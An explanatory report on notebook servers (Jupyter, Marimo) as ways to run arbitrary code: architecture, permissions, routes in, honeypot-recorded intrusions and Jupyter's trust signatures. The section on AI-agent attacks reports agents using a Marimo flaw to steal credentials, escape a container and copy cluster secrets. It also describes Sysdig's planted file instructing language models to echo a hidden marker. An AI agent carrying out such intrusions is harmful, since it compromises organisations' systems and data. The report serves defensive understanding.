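# Jupyter Servers and Notebooks as a Way to Run Arbitrary Code

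## What is a notebook server, and why does access to it mean running any code?

A computational notebook is a document that combines code, explanatory text and the results of running the code. A user opens it in a web browser, edits a piece of code, runs it, and sees the result underneath. The best-known notebook software comes from Project Jupyter, an open-source project that began as IPython, an interactive shell for Python. *Jupyter Notebook Attacks Taxonomy* (2024) estimates that GitHub, the code-hosting site, holds about 11 million public notebooks. Jupyter is also the main way AI researchers access the machines at American supercomputing centres.

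A notebook server is the web service that opens and saves notebook files and starts the processes that run their code. Jupyter Server is the main one. It may run on the researcher's own laptop or on a remote machine in a data centre. Either way, anyone who can log in to it can run any code with the permissions of the person who started it. An attacker who logs in can do this without exploiting a software flaw, because the server is designed to run code for its users.

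### Cells, kernels and loaded models

A notebook is a file with the ending .ipynb, made up of a sequence of cells. Most cells hold either code or formatted text. A rarer kind holds raw text that Jupyter copies unchanged when it converts the notebook to another format. Below each code cell, the file keeps whatever the cell produced when it last ran, such as a number, a chart or a fragment of a web page, so a colleague who receives the notebook can see the author's charts without running anything. The file is stored as JSON, a structured text format that any program can read and write. Nothing in the format guarantees that a saved output came from the code above it, so someone can edit a notebook by hand to show results that no code produced.

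The code runs in a kernel, a separate process that the server starts when someone opens the notebook. This is unrelated to an operating system's kernel. Each kernel handles one language. Python is the default, but *Jupyter as Common Technology Platform for Interactive HPC Services* (Milligan, 2018) reported 104 available kernels for around 60 languages. According to Jupyter's *Architecture* page, the server loads and saves the notebook file, while the kernel receives only the text of the cells that the user runs. Variables created in one cell stay in memory for later cells to use until the kernel process ends, and two browser windows attached to the same kernel share these variables.

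That persistence is much of the appeal for AI research. Loading a language model can take minutes and fill most of a graphics processor's memory. An ordinary script loads the model, runs the experiments written into it, and exits, so a new question means loading the model again. In a notebook, the researcher loads the model once, in the first cell. The second cell runs a prompt through it, and the third prints the activations of one layer (the intermediate numbers the model computes on the way to an answer). The researcher notices something odd in those numbers and writes a fourth cell that switches off part of the layer and runs the prompt again.

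In a 2021 note, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described this kind of work as "poking at" models: examining single activations in any layer, and altering or removing components to see what changes. It said that for small models, researchers often do this in Jupyter or in Colab, Google's hosted notebook service. They attach hooks, short functions that the PyTorch library calls whenever a chosen layer produces its output. The largest models do not fit on one computer, even one with several graphics processors, so they cannot run entirely inside one kernel. Notebooks are still a common way to share the methods. For example, Anthropic later released a library for tracing circuits inside language models, developed by Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski as fellows there, and included a demonstration notebook.

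Notebook servers also offer terminals, where a user can type commands directly to the operating system without using a notebook. In JupyterLab, Jupyter's current interface, a terminal is a full system shell. It runs on the same machine as the server, with the user's privileges, and according to Jupyter's *Terminals* page it keeps running after the user closes its tab.

### The path of one cell

Suppose the researcher has opened a notebook and types a cell that prints the size of one layer of a model.

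When the notebook opened, the browser sent the server a request naming the file and the kind of kernel it needed. According to Jupyter's *Architecture Diagrams* page, the server then launched a kernel process, gave it an identifier and recorded which notebook it belongs to. The kernel received a connection file containing a secret key and the network addresses it should listen on.

When the researcher presses "run", the browser puts the cell's text in an execute_request message, whose main field is a single string containing the code. A header gives the message a unique identifier. The browser sends the message to the server over a WebSocket, a two-way connection that a web page can keep open. Kernels use a different transport, the messaging library ZeroMQ, so the server takes the message off the WebSocket and passes it on through the right ZeroMQ socket.

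Each kernel has five of those sockets, and Jupyter's messaging specification gives each its own use. The "shell" socket receives requests to run code, and "IOPub" broadcasts output to every window attached to the kernel. The "stdin" socket lets running code ask the user for a line of text. The "control" socket carries shutdown and restart commands so that they don't have to wait behind a long computation, and "heartbeat" shows whether the kernel is still alive. The browser has only one WebSocket for all of this, so every message on it must carry the name of its channel, as Jupyter's *WebSocket kernel wire protocols* page explains.

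The kernel checks the signature on the message, publishes a "busy" status, and rebroadcasts the code so that other attached windows can show what is running. It then runs the code with access to the user's existing variables, so the new cell can use a model that an earlier cell loaded. The kernel returns printed text as a stream message, the value of the last expression as a result, and a chart as display data, often in several formats so that the browser can pick one. If the code fails, the kernel returns the error and its traceback. In either case, it sends a reply on the shell socket, marked "ok" or "error", and publishes an "idle" status when it has finished. Each of these messages contains a copy of the original request's header, which the browser uses to place the output under the right cell. When the researcher saves, the browser sends the whole document, including outputs, to the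 server, which writes it to disk.

The protocol carries code as a string, which the server relays to the kernel and the kernel runs. Nothing along this path checks what the code does, so a line that copies a layer to another machine goes through the same way as a line that prints the layer's size.

### Whose permissions the code has

The operating system treats the kernel like any other process run by the account that started the server. Milligan, who described the Jupyter service at the Minnesota Supercomputing Institute, notes that an unmodified notebook server doesn't try to gain or drop permissions relative to that user. The server lets a browser user access arbitrary files and run arbitrary code. Any limits come from outside the server, through file permissions or a container, which is an isolated environment with a restricted view of the machine. Jupyter can also use a gateway server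 to run kernels on other hosts, where the permissions of the account running the kernel apply.

Code running under a researcher's account can usually read the account's home directory and any project folders the team shares, which may include datasets and saved copies of models. The account often holds credentials, such as keys for a cloud provider or for logging in to other machines, in files or in environment variables (named settings that a process passes on to the processes it starts). A kernel starts with the server's environment variables, and Jupyter's guide for kernel authors warns administrators that a careless kernel configuration can expose sensitive ones. The code can also use whichever graphics processors the job has, and people have tried to hijack such processors to mine cryptocurrency.

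The network access that a kernel gives is easier to overlook. Milligan points out that the computing nodes at research centres typically sit on a restricted network that a user's laptop cannot reach directly. The centre puts a login service at the edge to connect the two. Code in a kernel on such a node is already inside the restricted network, and can try to connect to any storage system or internal service that the node can reach.

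Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them has the model. A kernel that has loaded a model holds those numbers as ordinary variables, so any code run in that kernel can write them to a file or send them anywhere the machine's network allows.

Researchers can study a model's internals without loading its weights into the notebook process. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes a remote service that runs large open models and gives researchers access to the internals through a programming interface, without giving them the parameters. Loading the model into the notebook's memory is simpler to set up and more flexible, but anyone who can access the server can then also access the weights.

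### Code execution as the stated purpose

"The whole point of Jupyter is arbitrary code execution," Jupyter's security documentation states, adding that the project does not want to limit what a notebook can do, since limits would make notebooks less useful. Once a user decides to run some code, that code counts as trusted and may do anything. The developers have a narrower goal, which is to prevent code from running merely because someone opened a notebook that another person wrote.

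Jupyter Server labels every request as a "read", a "write" or an "execute", and administrators can write rules that treat the three differently. "Execute" covers connections to kernels and terminals, and the documentation tells administrators to regard it as equivalent to having all the other permissions, since someone who can run code can get around limits on the other two. For example, if an administrator lets a visiting collaborator run code but blocks the requests that the server's file browser uses to read files, the collaborator can still open a file with one line of code in a cell, because the kernel runs under the same account as the server.

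A stolen login to a notebook server is enough to run commands on the server, whereas someone who steals a webmail password gets the mail in that account and would need to find a flaw in the software to run commands on the company's machines. In that respect a notebook server is closer to SSH, the standard program for logging in to a remote computer and typing commands there, except that it is reached at a web address and looks like a document editor.

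A notebook limited to a short list of permitted operations would probably be of little use in research, where the next operation is often one that nobody has written yet, although *Jupyter Notebook Attacks Taxonomy* criticizes the Jupyter project for giving security lower priority than scientific computing. Protection therefore has to come from deciding who can send code to a kernel and limiting what the kernel's account can access.

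### Three ways in

The most direct way to run code in someone's kernel is to connect to the server over the network and log in. By default, Jupyter Server requires a token, a random secret that the client must present, and accepts connections only from its own machine. Milligan calls this the assumption of a local user. It fails when the graphics processors are in one building and the researcher is in another, so people open the server to the network. Some also turn off the token, which the documentation advises against unless another layer controls access. Anyone who gets in can use the file browser, the kernels and the terminals.

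An attacker with no access to the server can still attack by sending the victim a notebook. The victim opens it in a browser that has already logged in, so the token doesn't protect them. The code cells do nothing until the victim runs them, but people often run notebooks from tutorials and colleagues without reading every line. Saved output is a subtler danger. It can contain the same scripts as any web page, and a script that ran inside the Jupyter page would have the victim's login and could send an execute_request just as the "run" button does. Jupyter therefore strips or blocks scripts in saved output unless a trust signature, a keyed digest on the user's own machine, shows that this user produced it.

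That filter has had flaws. OSV, a public database of software flaws, described one in OSV's *GHSA-mqcg-5x36-vfcg* (2026) in May and more fully in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2681* (2026) in July. A single click on a button in a notebook's saved output could trigger JupyterLab commands, including running code in a kernel, even if the victim had not run any cell. The button could look just like a legitimate control. The July entry rates the flaw 9.6 out of 10 on version 3 of CVSS, a standard severity scale, and 8.6 on version 4. According to that entry, the victim would see the code running and could stop it, but might not notice deleted files for some time. JupyterLab 4.5.7 and Notebook 7.5.6 contain the fix. The July entry reports no cases of anyone exploiting the flaw.

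The remaining way to run code is to bypass the server and connect directly to the kernel. A kernel listens on five ports for messages from any program, not only a notebook server. Its connection file contains the addresses and the key, so a program that can read the file can submit code without logging in. Jupyter makes the file readable only by its owner, and each message is signed with the key so that other users of the machine cannot submit their own code. This route hardly matters on a single-user laptop, since anyone able to read the file already controls the account, but it matters more on a cluster, where many people's processes may share one host. According to Jupyter's *Transport security for kernels* page, kernel traffic is unencrypted by default, so any process on the host that can reach the ports can read what the kernel sends back, even without the key.

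## What have attackers done with exposed notebook servers?

In most recorded attacks on notebook servers, the attacker connected over the internet to a server that did not ask for a login. Some attackers then mined cryptocurrency on the server's processors, and at least one ran a script to encrypt its files. In 2026, attackers mostly went after the credentials that a notebook's account holds for other systems. Nearly all the detailed reports come from security companies that ran honeypots, which are decoy systems left open to record what attackers do.

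### How a server ends up open

By default, a Jupyter Server requires a token and refuses connections from other machines. A stranger can open one in a browser only if someone has turned off both protections, usually for ordinary reasons.

To reach a remote machine from a laptop, a researcher tells the server to listen on all of the machine's network addresses. If the machine has a public address and no firewall blocks the port, anyone on the internet can connect. The access token still keeps strangers out, but by default it changes each time the server starts, which is inconvenient for people who restart often or share the server with colleagues. Some users set an empty token, perhaps believing that only their team can reach the machine.

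Containers make it easy to overlook a change in the address a notebook server listens on. A server that accepts connections only from its own machine can't be reached from outside its container, because the container counts as the machine. Container images for notebooks therefore commonly have the server listen on every address. The user then publishes a port, which tells the container software to forward traffic from a port on the host to a port inside the container. Docker, the best-known container software, publishes on all of the host's addresses unless the user specifies one, so someone who only wanted to open the notebook in a browser on the same computer may have opened it to the network as well. On Linux, Docker also writes its own firewall rules, which can let traffic through to a container even when the user's own firewall settings appear to block that port.

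Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, indexes services that answer on public addresses. Attackers can search it for notebook servers, which normally listen on port 8888, and try each result in a browser.

### How many servers are open

The most specific counts are old. Aqua Security, a container and cloud security company, queried the search engine Shodan for two blog posts in about 2022. *Threat Alert* counted about 200 internet-facing Jupyter notebooks without authentication and warned that some of them would be honeypots. *Real-world Cyber Attacks Targeting Data Science Tools* reported 10,000 notebooks reachable from the internet, of which 70, or under 1%, let anyone in. The gap between 70 and 200 gives an idea of how rough these counts are, since both came from the same company using the same search engine.

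In the same post, Aqua counted JupyterLab separately and found more than 70 instances on the internet, most of which had no login and already carried malware. It also found 66 installations of CoCalc, a collaborative workspace for mathematics and research that includes Jupyter notebooks, and 10 of them were open to anyone. Aqua had seen no attacks on the CoCalc machines and guessed that attackers either didn't know the product or didn't think it worth the effort.

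Bitsight, a company that rates organisations' security and continuously scans the whole internet, has more recent figures. Its page *Project Jupyter Jupyterlab Global Footprint* shows 61 observations of JupyterLab for which Bitsight could identify the owner's industry. All 61 are in technology, but Bitsight says its results over-represent that industry because service providers own the infrastructure their customers use. The scanner found 20 different versions of JupyterLab, and Bitsight matched 24 observations to each of two flaws numbered in 2026, so many of these servers were running out-of-date software.

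The Bitsight figure can't be used as a current count of open servers. It covers only owners whose industry Bitsight could identify, and a scan can detect JupyterLab even when it requires a token. Counts of servers without a login also miss servers that have a login but fail to enforce it because of a software flaw, as happened with Marimo in 2026.

### Ransomware, miners and stolen keys, 2022 to 2023

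In the ransomware case, Aqua's researchers put a Jupyter server on the internet with real notebooks and data files, so that it resembled a company's working environment. An attacker got in through the open configuration, downloaded some tools and pasted in a Python script by hand. The script took a password and a folder, encrypted the files below that folder and deleted the originals. It then deleted itself to hide the attack.

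Aqua Security called this the first Python ransomware aimed at Jupyter. No ransom note appeared. The researchers supposed that the attacker was experimenting, or that the honeypot shut down on its timer before the attack was complete, and they ran the script again in their own lab to study it. They also thought they recognised the attacker, who had first tested the server by downloading a small text file that Aqua had seen in many cryptomining attacks on Jupyter. The file contained what looked like a Russian word, which is poor evidence of nationality because anyone could have put it there. But the reuse of the file does suggest that somebody who had been mining on notebook servers was trying another way to make money from them.

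In most of the attacks that Aqua Security recorded on its Jupyter honeypots, the intruder first set up a way to get back in, for example by adding an SSH key, and then started a cryptominer. The most elaborate attack came from TeamTNT, a criminal group known for attacking cloud systems. Its scripts killed any miners that rival groups had left on the machine, installed their own, opened a back door, and collected local credentials and access keys. They also queried the cloud provider's metadata service, which a virtual machine uses to look up information about itself, and sent the results to the group's server. Other intruders installed Mirai, malware that uses infected machines to overwhelm websites with traffic, or tried to gain full administrator rights by exploiting recently published Linux flaws.

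Aqua reported that attackers had added entries to a Jupyter database called nbsignatures. Its conclusion that these entries would let the attackers back in is doubtful, because the database holds trust signatures, and an entry there doesn't log anybody in.

*Qubitstrike* (Bill, 2023) describes a mining campaign that focused much more on credentials. Cado Security Labs, now part of the security company Darktrace, first saw it on a high-interaction Jupyter honeypot, which gives intruders a real machine to work in. Someone connected from an IP address in Tunisia and opened a terminal in Jupyter. The intruder entered commands over 195 seconds, slowly enough that Cado thought a person was typing. They checked the processor, tested whether administrator access was possible, looked at the files in the folder, and ran a script downloaded from a public code-hosting site.

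That script installed a miner under a name that looked like part of Python, scheduled itself to run every day, and added the attacker's SSH key. It installed a rootkit, software that hides chosen processes from the machine's owner, and it could also wipe the system's login records. It searched the disk for credential files, including those for Amazon's and Google's clouds, and sent their contents to a private Telegram chat. Finally, it tried to log in over SSH to every machine the server had connected to before and run itself there. On a research machine, those could easily include other machines in the same cluster.

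Cado had planted a file of fake Amazon Web Services (AWS) keys on the honeypot, with alarms that go off when someone opens the file or tries to use the keys. Both alarms went off, the second shortly after the first. The attacker looked up which role the keys belonged to, then probably realised they were bait, since no further activity followed. Cado therefore recorded the attempt to move from the notebook into a cloud account, but not what the attacker would have done there.

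### The missing check in Marimo

Marimo is an open-source Python notebook whose server and code are separate from Jupyter's. It stores each notebook as a plain Python file and, when a value changes, reruns the cells that depend on it. It is much less widely known than the tools that usually attract mass attacks. In April 2026 it had about 20,000 stars on GitHub, while Langflow, an AI workflow builder that attackers had hit a little earlier, had more than 145,000.

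Like JupyterLab, Marimo offers a terminal in the browser, which communicates over a WebSocket. Marimo's other WebSocket connections check the user's login, but the terminal's connection checked only the mode in which Marimo was running and whether the platform supported terminals. If those checks passed, anyone who connected got a full shell with the privileges of the Marimo process, even if the owner had left the login switched on.

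The flaw is CVE-2026-39987. GCVE's *marimo Affected by Pre-Auth Remote Code Execution via Terminal WebSocket Authentication Bypass* (2026), a record in a public catalogue of software flaws, classes it as missing authentication for a critical function and rates its severity 9.3 out of 10. The record also marks attacks as automatable and the technical impact as total. Marimo's developers fixed the flaw in version 0.23.0.

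The Marimo flaw is much simpler than the JupyterLab one that OSV described, which required a click from the victim. An attacker only needed to reach the Marimo server. The terminal worked as its developers intended, but because a notebook server already includes a shell for its users, one missing login check let strangers use it.

### The first week

Marimo's maintainers published their advisory on GitHub at 21:50 UTC on April 8, 2026. Within hours, Sysdig, a company that sells monitoring for cloud systems, set up and watched vulnerable Marimo servers with several cloud providers. Sysdig's *Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE* (2026) reports the first exploitation at 07:31 the next morning, 9 hours and 41 minutes after the advisory. Nobody had yet published working attack code, but the advisory gave attackers enough information by identifying the connection that lacked the check.

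The intruder, who connected from an address in India, began with a nine-second scripted test that confirmed commands would run. Two minutes later they came back and looked around by hand. In a third session, from 07:43 to 07:45, they opened the application's settings file and found AWS keys and other secrets, all of which Sysdig had planted. They then tried to read every other file in the folder and searched for SSH keys. More than an hour later they returned, read the settings file again, and checked the command history, probably to see whether anyone else had broken in. They did not install a miner or leave a back door. Sysdig thought this looked like a person working through a list of targets.

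The widely reported 9 hours and 41 minutes is the time until somebody reached one of Sysdig's decoys, and other attackers may have broken into real servers earlier without anyone recording it. In the first 12 hours Sysdig also saw 125 other addresses scan or probe its decoys without exploiting the flaw, so most of the early visitors either hadn't worked out how to use it or were looking for something else. This case gives little support to Sysdig's suggestion that attackers are using AI to turn advisories into working exploits, because the company itself judged the intruder's exploration to be manual and the flaw is simple enough to exploit without AI.

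More attackers arrived over the following days. Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-39987 update*, counted 662 exploit events on Sysdig's decoys between April 11 and 14, from about a dozen sources in 10 countries. Intruders most often took credentials from environment variables. They searched for database passwords, cloud keys, and the names "openai" and "anthropic", which would turn up keys for paid access to those companies' models.

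Two intruders went further than collecting keys. One, connecting from Germany, accounted for 195 of the 662 events and spent more than three hours on the machine. This person tried over 15 ways of making it open a connection back to their own computer, which would have given them steadier control. When those failed, they took the address and password of a PostgreSQL database from the notebook's environment variables, logged in, and ran nine queries in five minutes to see what it held. The database was another decoy. The other intruder, using a group of IP addresses in Hong Kong, took a password from the notebook's settings file, logged in to a Redis data store and copied every entry, including session records that would have let them pose as an administrator. Neither had to exploit a flaw in the database software, because the notebook held a valid login for each.

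Another attacker, also connecting from Hong Kong, installed malware that gives remote control of a machine. They hosted it on Hugging Face, a site where AI developers share models and demonstrations, in a space named to imitate VS Code, a popular code editor. The malware had the same name as a legitimate tool for running AI agents. Neither name would stand out on a machine used for AI work, and Clark found that none of 16 reputation services flagged the Hugging Face domain as malicious. Tools that scan shared models for hidden code wouldn't have caught the malware either, because the space served files but contained no model.

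### Attacks by AI agents

On May 10, 2026, Sysdig recorded an intrusion that it attributes to an AI agent, a language model that runs commands and uses the results to choose its next step. The attacker entered through the Marimo flaw and took two cloud credentials from the machine. The attacker then used them from outside the notebook server to retrieve an SSH private key from AWS Secrets Manager, which stores passwords and keys. With that key, the attacker logged in to a bastion host, a machine that administrators use to reach the other machines on a private network, and from there copied the contents of an internal database.

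The attacker sent the requests to Secrets Manager through Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs small programs at many locations around the world. Twelve requests came from 11 different addresses in 22 seconds, so a defender checking each address separately would have seen almost nothing suspicious. The attacker then opened eight SSH sessions on the bastion and copied the database in less than two minutes. In *AI agent at the wheel*, Clark (2026) puts the whole attack at under an hour, although his timeline runs from 18:23 to 19:32. Much of that time was a pause between the attacker leaving the notebook and first using the stolen keys.

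Clark infers from the commands that the attacker used an agent. The attacker copied tables whose names fit a typical AI-workflow application, although nothing on the bastion identified the application that used the database. One command block opened with a comment in Chinese meaning "See what else we can do." The commands marked off and shortened their own output, which suits a program with limited memory for reading the results. At several points the attacker took a value, such as a password, from one command's results and used it in the next command.

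Some of this evidence is weaker than Clark makes it sound. People put comments in scripts too, so the Chinese comment would fit a prepared script about as well as an agent. The attacker asked the database for a list of its tables eight seconds before the first copy, and may have picked the table names from that list instead of guessing them. Clark accepts that any one of the output habits could appear in careful human work. His case depends on everything appearing together, within 113 seconds, on a system the attacker didn't know, across six network addresses. An agent is probably the best explanation for that combination, although this is still an inference from the command log.

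Sysdig published a second case on June 4, which it describes as fully automated. The agent again got in through the Marimo flaw. According to Sysdig, the earlier agents had treated the notebook as a source of AWS keys, while this one targeted the infrastructure the notebook ran on. The notebook was running in a container with access to the Docker socket, which programs use to control the container software. Code with access to the socket can start new containers that have full control of the host.

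The agent broke out of its container this way and read the host's password file and SSH keys. It then used a service-account token to copy every secret stored on the cluster. Kubernetes, the software that runs containers across the cluster's machines, gives these tokens to programs as credentials. Sysdig reports that the agent chose its method of escape during the attack and adapted to what it found. If several research groups share a cluster, those secrets could include credentials for all of them, so one group's out-of-date notebook could expose the other groups' credentials.

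Clark argues more broadly that agents let attackers add targets using computing time rather than an engineer's time. An attacker who relies on scripts has to write or adapt one for each new kind of target, and a script tends to stop when it meets a missing file or an unfamiliar database. An agent can read the error and try something else. If Clark is right, notebook servers are a natural target, because they differ so much in what they hold and what they can reach. But the evidence so far is a small number of intrusions, all through one flaw that is very easy to exploit. They show agents doing the work after entry, and they provide little evidence about whether agents could get into a server whose login check works.

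### Eight seconds to the bastion

A human attacker later followed the same route much faster. According to The Hacker News' *Human Attacker Exploits Marimo RCE, Reaches SSH Bastion in Eight Seconds* (2026), which reports on a Sysdig write-up of September 11, the attacker opened a new connection to the Marimo terminal at 18:57:22 and was using a stolen AWS key four seconds later. At 18:57:30, the attacker logged in to the bastion host with an SSH key from Secrets Manager.

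The eight seconds measure the last run of a prepared program. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the attacker had spent about four hours in earlier sessions writing and debugging Python tools on the compromised machine, and had left eight scripts there. After reconnecting, they started the whole chain with one command. Over a nine-hour session they typed more than 850 commands and used no publicly available attack tools that Sysdig recognised. The AI agent in May took about four minutes from its first AWS request to its first login on the bastion, but it was apparently working out the route as it went, so the two times don't show that the human was faster at the same task.

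The eight seconds still matter to defenders, because anyone who starts responding at the final connection is too late. Defenders had a better chance in the four hours beforehand, when the attacker ran hundreds of commands in a terminal on the notebook server and left files on it, well before logging in to the bastion. The attacker collected cloud credentials from the environment of the Marimo process and the Redis data store behind the application. The final step also depended on the notebook's AWS credentials having permission to read the bastion's key. Sysdig recommends narrowing such permissions.

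Sysdig believes that this attacker used no AI at any stage. Sysdig had planted a file in the vulnerable container that instructed any language model reading it to repeat a hidden marker in its output. Every AI-driven attacker that Sysdig had profiled exploiting this flaw repeated the marker, but this one looked at the file twice and did not.

The test has reliably caught careless agents in the cases so far, but a negative result is less informative. An agent that had learned to ignore instructions in the files it reads would also pass, and so would a person who asked a chatbot for help on another computer and typed in the answers. Sysdig's other evidence, hours of debugging by hand and tools built from scratch during the session, still makes a human operator likely. The company's advice applies in either case. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Sysdig tells defenders to look for the attacker's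 request for a key and login to the bastion, rather than for a particular style of typing.

### What honeypots leave out

A honeypot records what an attacker does after finding a server in more detail than most victims could reconstruct, but it is much less useful for estimating how often real servers are compromised. Sysdig's honeypots show that a new and unremarkable Marimo server could attract an attacker within half a day of the advisory, and real servers on the same cloud networks presumably faced the same scanning. Estimating a compromise rate would require knowing how many honeypots Sysdig ran, how many real Marimo servers were reachable, and how many owners updated in time, whereas Sysdig's reports count attacks and attacking addresses.

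Aqua's scan comes closer to evidence about real victims. It found about 70 JupyterLab servers on the internet, most of which already carried malware. Some may have belonged to other researchers collecting attacks, and the sample is small and several years old. Still, it suggests that someone will probably exploit a notebook server left open without a login for long enough.

The results also depend on the bait. Sysdig left AWS keys in the settings file, and intruders took them. The September attacker moved from the notebook to Secrets Manager to the bastion through a container in which Sysdig had set a trap, so Sysdig itself may have granted the permissions that made this possible. It is unclear from Clark's account of the May attack whether the target was a decoy or a customer's system, although Sysdig had a record of the commands on both the bastion and the notebook host. These cases are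 good evidence that attackers will follow such a path when it exists, but the attack logs can't show how many organisations have left one open.

Honeypots mostly record attackers who try every address they can find. Someone who wanted a particular laboratory's research would have little reason to touch an anonymous server rented from a cloud provider, and would probably leave a suspicious one quickly, as the Qubitstrike attacker seems to have done after testing the fake keys. The laboratory's own notebook servers might not be reachable from the internet. In that case the attacker would start with a stolen laptop or password, and a decoy on the public internet would not record the attack.

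Aqua, Darktrace and Sysdig all sell products that detect attacks like these, and they choose which cases to write up. Aqua's and Sysdig's posts explain which of their own tools or rules would have detected the attacks. The companies' logs are detailed and plausible, but striking cases are probably over-represented. On April 23, 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the Marimo flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, and gave federal agencies until May 7 to deal with it. CISA's entry in the flaw's public record, as GCVE reproduces it, links to Sysdig's April report, so the listing may rest partly on the same decoys and not be fully independent confirmation.

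Attackers in these cases stole credentials and database contents but no model weights. That is weak reassurance for an AI laboratory, because the decoys that Aqua, Cado and Sysdig describe held fake keys, databases and ordinary data files, with no weights to steal. A large model is also slow to copy through a notebook terminal, whereas a cloud key is a line of text. An attacker with the key can copy models from wherever the organisation stores them, and the theft would then appear in the storage service's records. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Sysdig's view that Marimo notebooks usually run on machines with graphics processors, large datasets and credentials for cloud and model providers. On a machine like that, the keys the April intruder took in under three minutes could be enough to reach the weights.

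## What does a notebook's trust signature protect, and what does it leave open?

A notebook server that accepts no outside connections can still be exposed to malicious files, because its owner opens notebooks from colleagues, tutorials and code-hosting sites. Jupyter's main defence against those files is the trust signature, which determines whether the outputs saved in a notebook may run scripts in the browser. The signature has no effect on what the notebook's code does when the user runs it. In 2026, Jupyter's developers also fixed several flaws that let a malicious file take over a session without a signature.

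### Why opening a notebook could run code

When a cell draws an interactive chart, its output often contains HTML for the layout and JavaScript that makes the chart respond to the mouse. If the browser ran the saved JavaScript whenever someone opened the notebook, the notebook's author could use the reader's login to run code in a kernel. This attack is a form of cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs in a victim's browser as if it belonged to the site being visited.

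Jupyter's security documentation explains that a notebook contains its own output, unlike most program files, and displays that output where scripts can run, unlike most documents.

IPython 2.0 introduced rules for which notebook content to trust. Jupyter trusts output that the current user generated. It sanitises all other HTML by removing anything that could run, and it never executes other people's JavaScript. In text cells, it doesn't trust HTML or JavaScript even in the user's own notebooks. That broke the common practice of hiding styling code in text cells, and the documentation describes security as "always at odds with convenience".

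The documentation summarizes the test for trust as "Did the current user do this?" The server has to keep its own record to answer that, because whoever sent the file could have written anything in it.

### How a notebook becomes trusted

IPython Development Team's *Utilities for signing notebooks*, an older copy of the code that does the signing, shows how the record works, and Jupyter's current reference pages list the same main operations. The software first creates a secret key from 1,024 random bytes and writes it to a file that only the user's account may read. When the user runs and saves a notebook, the server feeds the whole document (code, text, outputs and metadata) into a standard calculation known as HMAC, together with the key:

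s = HMAC-SHA256(k, N)

Here k is the key, N is the content of the notebook, and s is the signature, a string of 64 hexadecimal digits. Changing one character of N gives a completely different s. Someone who doesn't know k has no practical way to work out the right s for a notebook they have written.

The server adds the signature s to nbsignatures.db, a small database in the user's Jupyter data folder that only that user can write to. When the user next opens a notebook, the server recalculates s from the file and looks for it in the database. If it finds a match, the browser may run the scripts in the saved outputs. Otherwise the browser shows sanitised versions of those outputs.

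Early versions kept the signature in the notebook's own metadata. According to IPython's *Module*, a reference page for an old release, the software compared that signature with a newly calculated one, so only the secrecy of the key prevented forgery. With signatures in a separate database, the key matters less but still helps, because someone who could write to the database but not read the key file wouldn't know which entry to add.

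The signature depends only on the notebook's content, so a user can rename or copy a trusted notebook and it stays trusted. Editing the file in another program breaks the match, even if the edit only corrects a spelling mistake. A notebook can also lose its trusted status if its signature goes unused for a long time. In the older code, the database holds 65,535 signatures by default, and when it grows past that limit, the software deletes the least recently used quarter.

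While a notebook is open, Jupyter tracks trust for each output separately. Outputs the user generates by running a cell are trusted for that session, even if the file is not. When the user saves, the server signs the notebook only if no untrusted outputs remain. If a user opens a stranger's notebook, re-runs half of it, saves it and reopens it later, every output will therefore be untrusted, including the ones they generated.

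When a notebook is saved, the trust check doesn't examine what an output would do. In the older code, printed text and error messages always pass, but any chart or displayed value in an untrusted cell fails, even if it is a plain number.

Users who can't or don't want to re-run a notebook can mark it as trusted with the command "jupyter trust" or through the File menu. Jupyter then calculates a signature for the file as it stands and adds it to the database without inspecting the outputs.

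### A notebook passed between two colleagues

Suppose Lena has spent six hours of computing time measuring how a model's layers respond to a set of prompts, and her notebook ends with an interactive chart. When she saves it, her server stores a signature calculated with her key. Then she sends the file to Omar.

Omar's server calculates a signature with his key and finds no match. He can read Lena's text and code and see her ordinary images, but in place of the interactive chart he sees only what survived sanitising, perhaps an empty box. This is the correct behaviour, since Omar didn't generate that output. Jupyter's documentation describes three ways for him to see the chart.

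Jupyter protects Omar from a script in a chart, but the most natural way for him to get the chart back is to run the whole notebook again. This takes six hours and needs access to the same model. It also runs every line of Lena's code with Omar's permissions, so it would be the worst choice if the file had come from an attacker.

He can also mark the notebook as trusted, which the documentation describes as "annoying, but easy". He then accepts every script in every saved output, and hardly anyone reads the long strings where the file stores them. If he adds a cell, saves the file and returns it, Lena's server won't recognise the new version, and she will have to trust it too. People who exchange notebooks every day will probably trust them without thinking about it.

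The remaining option is for Lena and Omar to share a signature database by setting both their servers to keep signatures in the same folder while they work on the project. In the older code, this setting also moves the key file, which is necessary because signatures made with different keys would never match. The software makes the key readable only by the person who created it, so the group must also loosen that permission by hand. The shared folder may be a problem too, because research groups usually keep shared folders on network disks, and the code includes a suggestion to move the database off a network disk if it fails to open.

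Once the shared database works, Omar sees Lena's chart without any extra step. But Jupyter now checks whether anyone in the group generated the output, rather than whether Omar did. An intruder who controlled one member's account could sign a notebook with the shared key, and its scripts would run for every colleague who opened it.

### What "trusted" doesn't mean

The signature affects only how the browser displays saved outputs. Jupyter doesn't look one up when Omar presses "run".

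A notebook can become trusted without anyone approving it. Suppose an attacker writes a notebook with a single cell that would delete Omar's files, clears all the outputs, and sends it to him. If Omar saves the notebook without running it, the server finds no untrusted outputs and signs it. Jupyter now treats the notebook as trusted, but the cell will still delete his files if he runs it.

The signature also doesn't identify an author. A database entry contains only the digest, the name of the algorithm and the time the software last encountered the digest. Because the same key creates and checks signatures, Omar couldn't use an entry to prove to anyone else where a notebook came from.

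Any program that runs under Omar's account can read his key and use it to sign any notebook. The signing code is an ordinary Python library that a notebook cell can call. Socket's *jupyter trust*, a catalogue page for an unofficial JavaScript package, describes code that works on the signature database directly, without Jupyter. An attacker who can already run code as Omar gains little from signing notebooks. The entries that Aqua Security found in this database on its honeypots may therefore be innocent, since the server adds one whenever somebody runs and saves a notebook. At worst, an intruder could have left a signed notebook with a script in its output for the owner to open later.

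Jupyter's trust signature works very differently from the code signing that operating systems use to check applications. A software publisher signs a program with a private key, anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and a certificate links that key to the publisher's name. The signature is distributed with the program, and the operating system can refuse to start a program that lacks one. Jupyter's signature stays on one user's machine, and a notebook without one runs normally except for the scripts in its saved outputs. An organisation that wants to approve code before it runs therefore needs a different mechanism.

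### The 2026 flaws

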